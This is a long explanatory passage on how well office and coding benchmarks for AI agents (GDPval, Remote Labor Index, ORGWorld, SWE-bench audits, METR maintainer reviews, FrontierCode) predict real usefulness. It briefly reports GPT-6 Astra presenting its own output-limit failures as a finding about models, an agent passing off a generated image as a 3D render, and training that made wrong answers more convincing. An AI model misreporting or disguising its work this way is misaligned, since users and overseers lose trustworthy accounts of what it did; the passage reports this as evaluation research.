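For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable that an expert produced, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives the example of an accounting task whose deliverable is a profit-and-loss report for an autumn music tour. The 220 public tasks take a professional nearly seven hours each on average.

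Other experts in the same occupation score a model by comparing its deliverable with the human one, without being told which is which. A comparison takes over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 paper, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. The researchers work at OpenAI, so their finding that a competitor's model did best is fairly credible.

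The other 52.4% of the model's work may still have been usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's. The experts rated about 29% of these as bad or catastrophic, preferred GPT-5's version in 23%, and found the rest acceptable but weaker than the human's. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, which is its success rate if an employer needs work as good as an experienced professional's. If acceptable work is enough, its success rate on these figures is about 82%.

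Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save, with much the same formula as in the Heron and Plover example. Reviewing a deliverable took 109 minutes on average, and doing the task by hand took 404. If a professional tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task whenever the model's version loses, the expected time is

5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

where the 5 is the model's own working time. That is 11% less than working alone. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been better off without the model. These are projections, since nobody timed professionals using the models' drafts.

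Newer models almost certainly do better than 47.6%, but comparable scores are hard to find. For example, OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). Expert grading is also expensive, so other researchers use judge models. The three judges in *Joules-to-GDP* agreed with one another 72–77% of the time, but that doesn't measure whether they agree with accountants. The grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts.

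The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance work. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

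The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results: 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that this figure covered only the 218 projects that evaluators had finished when US export controls interrupted the testing.)

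Some of the increase probably comes from a better harness. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and worked with a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual limit.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out at about the same time, and both compare a model's deliverable with a professional's. The best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests supply a brief and the input files, and neither involves talking to a client, so a difference in realism is unlikely to explain the gap. The main difference is the kind of work. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve 3D modelling, architecture, video or audio, and the agent has to operate specialised programs. An insurer would learn little from the 2.5% or the 15.8% about how well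 a model handles claims.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with a judge model. It calibrated the judge on older agents, whose projects people had accepted 3.3% of the time, and then applied it to newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A judge like this can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often they succeed.

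One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can get a score wrong. A client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. The agent's picture looked good, but an image generator had made it, and the 3D model was crude and malformed. To notice this, the judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, which is the kind of task agents are bad at.

### Finding the context

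*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the software company Databricks, criticises GDPval for putting the full context in its prompts, with fewer than two files on average, whereas employees rarely receive a request with exactly the right files attached. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. When they gave GPT-5 prompts 42% as long as the originals, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, its results got worse.

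*OfficeQA Pro* has 133 questions about US Treasury bulletins, which cover nearly a century and run to 89,000 pages. Each question has one correct answer, and finding it may require figures from several issues, including figures that later issues revised. Leading models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly from memory and fewer than 12% with access to the web. When given the bulletins, agents averaged 34.1%, and none reached 50%.

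These questions are hard partly because the documents are difficult to read as well as to search. The bulletins before 1996 are scans, and many contain complicated tables with changing units and long footnotes. When Databricks converted the documents beforehand with its own commercial tool, scores rose by an average of 16.1% in relative terms, or roughly 5 points. Databricks sells the tool, so it has an interest in this result. Still, some of the failures plausibly came from misreading old scans, which wouldn't be a problem for a firm with clean digital files.

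Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, tested how having to find the relevant files affects agents' performance. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from historical data that a real company had donated. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events at the company, and each expert separately picked the files needed for each task. Agents did every task both with only an expert's selection, usually about nine files, and with all the hundreds of files that the employee in that job could see. The instructions, scoring and computing budget stayed the same.

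| Agent | Criteria met with selected files | Criteria met with everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 79.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% | 59.7% |
| All three | 76.7% | 68.0% |

Having to find the relevant files lowered agents' scores by 8.7 points on average (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). When agents read the necessary evidence, they did about equally well in both conditions, meeting 84.2% of criteria with all the files and 82.7% with only the selected ones. But they read it 72.8% of the time when they had to look for it, compared with 90.4% when they didn't. The extra files didn't seem to confuse agents that had found the right ones, so a better search tool might close most of the gap.

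The three agents ranked in the same order with selected files as with all the files, which suggests that rankings can transfer. The gaps between them changed, however. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 7.7 points with selected files and by 14.2 points with all the files, so a buyer who saw only the first result might have chosen the cheaper of the two and later regretted the choice.

Swapping one expert's selection of files for the other's changed the score on a task by 6.6 points on average, although both experts had over ten years in the industry. The study covers only one company and eight tasks, and on one of them the agents did better with all the files. It is still the clearest measurement of what GDPval's tidy prompts leave out, and the effect is much smaller than the low scores on *OfficeQA Pro* might suggest.

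### Several rounds of exchange

Office requests are often incomplete, so the agent has to ask for the missing details. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, tested this in 2025 with CRMArena-Pro, a set of sales and service tasks in a simulated company. The leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time when the whole request came in one message, but only about 35% of the time when a simulated user revealed the details over several messages.

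Those models are now well out of date. *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) tested two newer models connected to 17 live business accounts, including Salesforce, Gmail and Zendesk. Fable 5 completed all 47 tasks, and GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, completed 45. The test comes from Composio, a company that sells connections between agents and business software, so it had reason to choose tasks that would go well. The test did not repeat CRMArena-Pro, and it doesn't show whether agents still do worse when they get the details a bit at a time.

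*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) provides more recent evidence, though only for programming. Each of its 101 assignments places a coding agent in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handover note and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the finished software but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

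Xuan then gave two models, Seed Evolving and GPT-6 Astra, all the requirements at the start. Their test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments. So having to ask colleagues made the work worse, but it wasn't why so few assignments were complete. Even agents that knew all the requirements almost always left something unfinished or broken. A score that is already close to zero can't fall much further, so it's a poor measure of how much a realistic feature lowers performance.

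Many of the agents' mistakes resemble those that employees make. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about an item to the right colleague, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues knew. When a colleague put off answering, agents tended not to ask again. Of the requirements that agents reported as complete, 31% failed their tests.

All of this depends on how closely a simulated colleague resembles a real one. Simulated colleagues have fixed knowledge and follow rules about when to reveal it, whereas real ones may be on holiday or confidently give a wrong answer, but may also notice and correct the agent's misunderstanding without being asked. It isn't obvious whether simulation makes the work harder or easier overall. Simulated colleagues are probably a fair test of whether an agent asks questions and follows up, and a weaker test of whether it can get on with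 people.

### One company's own records

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *EnterpriseClawBench* from real requests that staff at an AI startup with more than 100 employees made to an agent over three months. They uploaded files and expected documents, spreadsheets or web pages in return. The researchers recovered 5,291 requests and made 852 test tasks from them.

The five in six requests that the researchers dropped matter for the same reason as the code changes that Jimenez and colleagues left out of SWE-bench. To be kept, a request had to make sense on its own, and the researchers had to be able to recover its files and rerun it in isolation. The researchers then rewrote each remaining request as a single prompt. These tasks are therefore more realistic than CRMArena-Pro's in that the files and requests are real, but less realistic in that they leave out the original back-and-forth.

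GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the highest score on 120 manually checked tasks, at 0.663. The score combines automatic checks, such as whether the right kind of file exists and opens, with a judge model's ratings of accuracy, relevance, depth, usefulness and clarity, so it isn't a success rate. Models did worse on marketing and finance tasks than on most others. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these tasks rely more on the company's own conventions, which are rare in public data.

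The judge was much better with text than with visual work. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with people's on 24 text outputs, but −0.26 on 24 visual outputs, such as slides and rendered spreadsheets. With so few outputs, the negative correlation is compatible with no relationship, and it gives no evidence that the judge can tell a good slide from a bad one. Outsiders can't check the rest, because the startup's data is private.

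#### How much depends on the harness

*EnterpriseClawBench* also ran many models in more than one harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three harnesses (Claude Code, DeepAgents and OpenClaw) but 0.458 in Hermes. On the full set of 852 tasks, the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.766 and 0.749 in the same harness. Moving Sonnet to Hermes therefore lowered its score by roughly ten times the gap between the two best models.

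Zhong and colleagues looked at the records of these runs to find out why. Claude models tend to explore the files, run scripts and fix their own mistakes. Hermes more often stopped these actions with approval checks or cut off the work before the agent had saved its output, and many sessions ended with no stable file to score.

Many firms also require approval before an agent runs a script, and for them the 0.458 may be the better guide, even if the harness seems badly matched. The relevant score for a firm is the one the model gets in the harness the firm will use, with the permissions it will grant.

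Harness effects also occur outside office tasks and in strong models. EconoTimes reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's model. A smaller effect appeared on GDPval, where Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points with a prompt telling it to check its files carefully, including converting each page to an image and looking at it. Differences in harness or prompt may explain part of the gap between any two published scores.

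#### An employer's own standard

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards the organisation applies to its own staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

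In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A scorer that checked only for completeness and clear writing could have passed the report.

Newer models haven't changed the result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. The same two models top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so leading a general ranking evidently doesn't guarantee work that a particular employer would accept. Epoch AI is an unusual employer, though, and a firm with simpler tasks or lower standards might be satisfied sooner.

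### A full day with rules

Most of these tests score one job at a time, but *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) scores an entire working day. It consists of 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a handbook. Each handbook has 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Over nine simulated hours, the agent deals with routine requests while running a project across departments. Only colleagues can do some parts of the project, and new events keep occurring.

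A program checks the results, the timing and whether the agent did anything forbidden. The agent passes a day only if it meets every responsibility and breaks no prohibition. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

#### What all-or-nothing scoring does

Suppose a day consists of ten steps, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it gets all ten right is

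0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so an agent that is right 95% of the time fails four days in ten. At 99% per step it would pass 90% of days, and at 85% it would pass 20%.

The same calculation also works in reverse, giving a success rate per step from a score for whole days. If every *ORGWorld* day had ten independent steps, Fable 5.2's 69.6% would correspond to getting 96.4% of steps right, Gemini 4 Carbon's 55.4% to 94.3%, and a score of 20% to 85.1%. The gap of about 50 points between the highest and lowest of these scores would shrink to about 11 points per step. Real workdays surely have more than ten steps, which would make the differences per step smaller still.

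The steps in a job aren't independent. An agent that misreads the handbook may make several mistakes on one day and none on others. If a day has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it would pass 95% of days if its mistakes always came together, but only 50% if no two ever fell on the same day. We can't work out the pass rate for a whole job from the average success rate on its parts without knowing how the failures cluster.

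Which score is more useful depends on how the agent is supervised. If an employee checks each step before the next one starts, the success rate per step is more informative, because the employee can correct a mistake before it spoils the whole day. If the agent works unsupervised, the daily rate is closer to what the firm will experience. But the daily rate counts both a missed request and a forbidden payment as one failed day, and most employers would want to know which had happened.

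Fable 5.2's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is also less certain than it appears from the percentages. The scores match passes on 39 and 31 of the 56 days, a difference of eight. If the days were independent trials, the 95% interval around Fable 5.2's score would be about plus or minus 12 points. The gap between these two models and the 13 that scored below 20% is much too large to be due to chance.

#### The size of the workload

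A full day of work also involves having many tasks open at once. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes a test of three agent systems in which the completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the number of simultaneous tasks rose from 12 to 46. The rates were low to begin with, and the agents had to work through the graphical interface of Microsoft Office, so the exact figures may not apply to newer agents. But a pass rate from tasks run one at a time could overstate how well an agent would handle dozens at once.

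### Realism or harder tasks

Differences in scores between these benchmarks don't show how much each realistic feature lowers performance, and more realistic benchmarks don't always have lower scores. Fable 5.2's pass rate on *ORGWorld*'s simulated workdays was higher than the average agent's score on *OfficeQA Pro*, although a workday with 15 colleagues is much closer to office life than a quiz on Treasury bulletins. *ORGWorld* tested newer models, and the bulletins in *OfficeQA Pro* were hard to read.

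Only a comparison on the same kind of task can separate the two. In such comparisons, having to look for files lowered scores by 8.7 points in the study by Hua and Lian, and getting the request in pieces lowered them by about 23 points for the 2025 models on CRMArena-Pro. Collecting requirements from colleagues lowered scores by about 16 points on the tests in *SWE-CoWork*. We can't add these drops up to predict their combined effect, because they come from different models and tasks, and an agent that asks good questions might also be good at finding files.

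Other low scores mainly reflect a choice of difficult work. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to earn the most money, such as chip design and quantitative trading. The best model scores 12%. They left out government, real estate and insurance, and they argue that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake if the aim is to track the most advanced models. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the 12% nearly useless to an insurer, whose staff do different work.

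Office benchmarks are likely to be harder than office work because their builders look for tasks that models fail. A test on which every model scores 98% can't be used to rank them. Many of the requests in Microsoft's Copilot data were to improve some text or look something up. If models handle those requests well, scores from long professional projects will understate how well they do everyday work. Scores from tidy, self-contained items may still overstate performance.

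Removing simulation altogether doesn't settle the matter either. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up businesses and run them with real customers and money. One business, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177. Another, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503. With so few sales, luck may matter more than skill, and a loss doesn't show whether the agent had a bad idea or carried it out badly. Inventing a business is also something few employees have to do.

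A firm can measure the effect of realism on its own work with a fairly small test. It could take 50 past requests and run each one twice, first with the right files attached and then with only the access an employee would have. The difference in scores would be the effect of having to find the context. The second score would be a better estimate of how the model will perform at the firm, provided that the requests are a fair sample and someone who knows the work does the scoring.

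### When tests stop being difficult

Office tests go out of date quickly, so a low score from even a year ago is weak evidence that a model can't do the work today. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year, and Composio's 47 tasks were too easy for Fable 5 by the time the results came out. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% in about 75 minutes for the company's previous model.

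Replacing easy tasks keeps a test useful for comparing models, but the average then leaves out some of the work that models do well. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If an employer with 20 regular tasks dropped each one from its test once a model could do it, after a few years models might do 12 of the 20 without help and score 65% on the remaining eight. To measure how much of the job a model can do, the employer would have to count the 12 as well.

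## Benchmark scoring compared with the judgement of people who use the output

A benchmark's scorer can pass work that nobody would use, or fail work that would have been fine. The most direct way to measure how often this happens is to compare the scorer's results with the judgement of people who would have to use the same output. Most of the good evidence is about code, because public software projects already have maintainers, the programmers who decide which proposed changes to accept, or "merge".

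An average score can look right even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 code changes and a maintainer would merge 60 of them. If the tests fail 10 of those 60 and pass 10 of the other 40, the score is still 60%, but one verdict in five is wrong. The score would be too high for a model that made mostly the kind of mistake the tests miss.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

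METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 code changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of these had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from a model.

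The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human changes. Reviewers evidently differ about what is good enough, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 57% of issues, and that the maintainers would have merged a change for about 22%, or 33% after the adjustment.

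The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes. The 68% could easily be 13 points too high or too low, and METR's error bars don't allow for this. The gap would still be large, at about 17 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many were poorly written, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A firm might not care much about style, so METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores still fell by roughly half.

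Whether models keep their benchmark ranking in real use is less certain. METR estimated the length of task each model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Task length, judged by tests | Task length, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
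| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties for last with the maintainers, who found its code much lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, so the table is only weak evidence that a ranking can change when people do the scoring.

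The reviews also differed from normal ones. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. But each agent had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. In a firm where reviewers send work back, many more changes might eventually be accepted, but the reviewers would spend more time on them.

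Subtracting 24 points from a coding score does not give a reliable acceptance rate, because the gap differed between projects. It was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. The five models tested are also old by now. A firm that wants a correction for its own code has to get its own reviewers to measure one.

### How much work a rejected change leaves

A rejected code change may need only a small repair. METR examined this in its *Research Update* (2025), using 18 tasks from its trial of developer speed. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and found none ready to merge.

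Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the "none" is less striking than it sounds. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't work properly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original programmers had taken per task.

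In the earlier example of Heron and Plover, staff redid every bad draft from scratch. If they could repair each one in a third of that time, a lower acceptance rate would matter much less. METR's repair times are rough guesses by people who didn't write the original code, but buyers need this kind of figure, and a pass rate doesn't include it. The standard for acceptance also matters. Both projects in the study are large and have strict rules about documentation and testing, which a firm might sensibly skip for a script that one analyst uses.

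### Tests that reject good code

Benchmark scoring can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

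In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution failed if it used a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. For example, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a single change, and the description given to the model covered only one of them, but the model had to pass the tests for all three.

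The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are likely. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark if the other 362 are sound. Epoch AI had estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems were flawed.

This is relevant to METR's result because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption by having maintainers review some failing changes for 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a good change on only one. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. At that rate, the adjusted acceptance rate would be about 44%, and the gap between score and acceptance would shrink from 24 points to about 13. A benchmark can contain both tests that are too lax and tests that are too strict, and the lax ones appear to have had the larger effect on these five models.

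OpenAI's audit also found that models' training data contained some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from later versions of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over as many as 15 turns. All three, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce details of some original fixes or problem descriptions. One did so when given only a problem's identification number.

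Memorising benchmark solutions doesn't help a model work on a firm's private code. It also hides faults in the tests, because a model that has memorised the human solution can meet requirements missing from the task description. By February 2026 the best score was around 81%, and OpenAI concluded that further gains mostly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

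OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on July 8, 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. A pipeline of AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human engineers counted 249. The two disagreed most about tests that were too lax, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline.

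OpenAI attributes many of these faults to how the benchmarks were made. Programmers wrote the issues and tests for colleagues, often after long discussions. The tests check one particular change, and the programmers never had to make them fair to outsiders who solved the problem differently.

### Writing a maintainer's standards into the scorer

One response is to have maintainers write down what they would look for in a review and then automate the checking. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, takes this approach. Its first version had 150 tasks from 36 projects, and maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

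They divided their criteria into blocking ones, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and lesser ones such as readability. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Programs check whatever they can, and a judge model assesses qualities that are hard to test.

Several of the methods deal with faults like those OpenAI found. A language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so a function with an unexpected name no longer fails. The scorer also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code doesn't detect the bug. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to get a bad solution past the scorer and writes a valid alternative solution to check that the scorer accepts it.

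In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a C++ program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output couldn't have caught this. The maintainer still made it a blocking fault, because if a programmer later changed where the function sends its output, the remaining lines of each long warning would go to the wrong place.

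Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added tasks from more projects, larger changes and 43% more blocking criteria. Some of the new criteria check whether an agent fixes a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Scores fell, and the differences between models grew:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
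| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

The top two models kept their places, but SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of eight. Because the tasks and the criteria changed together, the table can't show which change lowered its rank. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

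The 49.1% figure is the share of changes that meet one maintainer's written list of criteria. The share that a maintainer would merge should be at least as high, since a change that meets every blocking criterion can still lose marks for lesser faults. A different maintainer might have written a noticeably different list, as METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged.

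Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. That figure comes from the company's own analysis of agents' attempts. Blind reviews by maintainers who hadn't written the criteria would be stronger evidence. I still expect FrontierCode to predict acceptance better than tests alone, because it checks most of the things METR's maintainers complained about.

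Even merged human code is an imperfect standard. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviews repeatedly turned up cases the original changes had overlooked. An AI agent found a security hole in one of the originals.

### Summaries

Automatic scoring is weaker for summaries than for code, because a summary can't be run to check that it works. Word-overlap measures such as ROUGE can give a high score to a summary that reverses the meaning. If the reference is "The board rejected the merger", the summary "The board approved the merger" would seriously mislead an office that relied on it, but it matches four of the five words and scores 80% on the simplest version of ROUGE. "Directors turned down the deal" would be an acceptable summary but scores only 20%.

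A faithfulness check would get both of these right. It tests for statements that the source doesn't support, using either a judge model, as in FACTS Grounding, or a smaller model trained for the purpose. It is weak at catching omissions, because deciding what a busy reader needs takes more than a comparison with the source. For example, the summary "The board met on Tuesday" would pass even if the minutes show that the board rejected the merger at that meeting.

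In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator, had its staff grade summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Colleagues had written some of the summaries and Llama 2 the others, and the graders didn't know which were which. They looked for things the regulator cared about, such as mentions of the regulator itself and recommendations for new rules. The human summaries earned 81% of the available marks and the model's earned 47%. Graders thought the model's summaries could create more work, because someone would have to check them against the originals. The trial used only five submissions and a model that was weak even then, so it provides almost no evidence about current models, but its grading scheme is still worth copying.

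Williams and colleagues published a larger and newer comparison in 2025, conducted at the University of California, San Francisco. Twenty-two physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays. Each stay had one summary by a physician and one by a language model, and the reviewers did not know which was which. The overall ratings were nearly equal, at 3.77 out of 5 for the physicians and 3.67 for the model. The model's summaries were more concise but less complete, and they averaged about 2.9 errors each, compared with 1.8 for the physicians' summaries. These error counts included omissions, which a faithfulness check would not count.

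These results, from people who know the documents and would use the summaries, suggest that models had become much better at summarisation since the Australian trial, though the documents and graders were different. A hospital that looked only at the overall ratings of 3.77 and 3.67 would miss the difference in errors. The physicians rated the potential for harm as low for both kinds of summary, but higher for the model's.

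### Explanations

Readers can be worse judges of an explanation than benchmark scorers are. Someone who asks for an explanation usually doesn't know the answer, so they can tell whether the explanation is clear and sounds plausible, but often not whether it is correct.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers about a long passage were correct, and compared their verdicts with an answer key. They then trained the model by a common method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of, and repeated the test. People approved of more answers after the training, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points.

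The model was small and the readers were short of time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models, though many office readers are short of time too. A test like MT-Bench, where the judge agrees with people about which answer they prefer, could have the same weakness. When an insurer tests explanations of rejected claims, an expert should check whether the reasons are correct, and a customer should then try to use the explanation, for example to say what documents an appeal would need. A rating of how convincing the explanation was can't replace either check.

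### Plans

A program that checks a plan against stated limits can wrongly accept or reject it. The program cannot check limits that nobody wrote down, so the 19-hour drive to Colorado passed every rule in *TravelPlanner*, though few travellers would accept it. It also applies every stated limit strictly, so a plan that goes $20 over a budget of $15,100 would fail, even though most travellers would probably take it.

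Suppose a model plans the office move from the earlier example, and a program confirms that all forty staff have desks, the phones stay open and the move is within budget. The facilities manager might immediately reject the plan because it puts two feuding teams in one room. She might also approve a plan that the program rejects for closing the phones for ten minutes at six in the morning.

The closest evidence comes from Epoch AI's test of models on its own regular work. The best models met 65% of the criteria but produced nothing the organisation would have accepted unchanged. Only some of the tasks involved planning, so the result isn't an estimate for plans alone. It does show that work can meet most of the criteria and still be unacceptable when one serious fault is enough to send it back.

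### Rare and costly errors

Even if a benchmark's scores matched users' judgements on every item, its success rate could mislead a buyer because it counts all failures equally. In a hypothetical example, two models each write 1,000 letters to an insurer's customers. An awkward sentence costs $4 of an employee's time to fix, while a letter that promises cover the policy excludes costs $5,000 because the insurer honours it. The two models could therefore have the same success rate but cost the insurer very different amounts.

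| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable letters | 950 | 980 |
| Awkward letters | 50 | 18 |
| False promises | 0 | 2 |
| Success rate | 95% | 98% |
| Total cost of errors | $200 | $10,072 |

The second model has the higher success rate, but its errors cost about 50 times as much. Average quality scores would be no better than success rates for comparing the models, since two terrible letters in 1,000 barely lower the average.

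A typical test would probably miss the problem altogether. If the second model makes a false promise in 2 letters out of 1,000, the chance that a test of 200 letters contains none is

0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67.

The insurer would need about 1,500 letters for a 95% chance of seeing even one. And if a test of 500 letters turns up no false promises, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, which at $5,000 each would cost $30 per letter. (The usual shortcut is that after *n* trials with no failures, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 3/*n*.)

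It helps to sort failures by seriousness, as the physicians in San Francisco did when they rated each error's potential for harm. METR's categories partly do this too, since a change that breaks other code is usually worse than one with clumsy style. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find the rarest errors. The insurer could instead write 200 requests designed to draw a false promise from the model, such as messages from customers who insist that an agent already agreed to pay. The failure rate on those requests wouldn't be the rate in ordinary work, but they would be far more likely than a random sample to expose the fault before a customer did.

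## Experiments in which people work with a model

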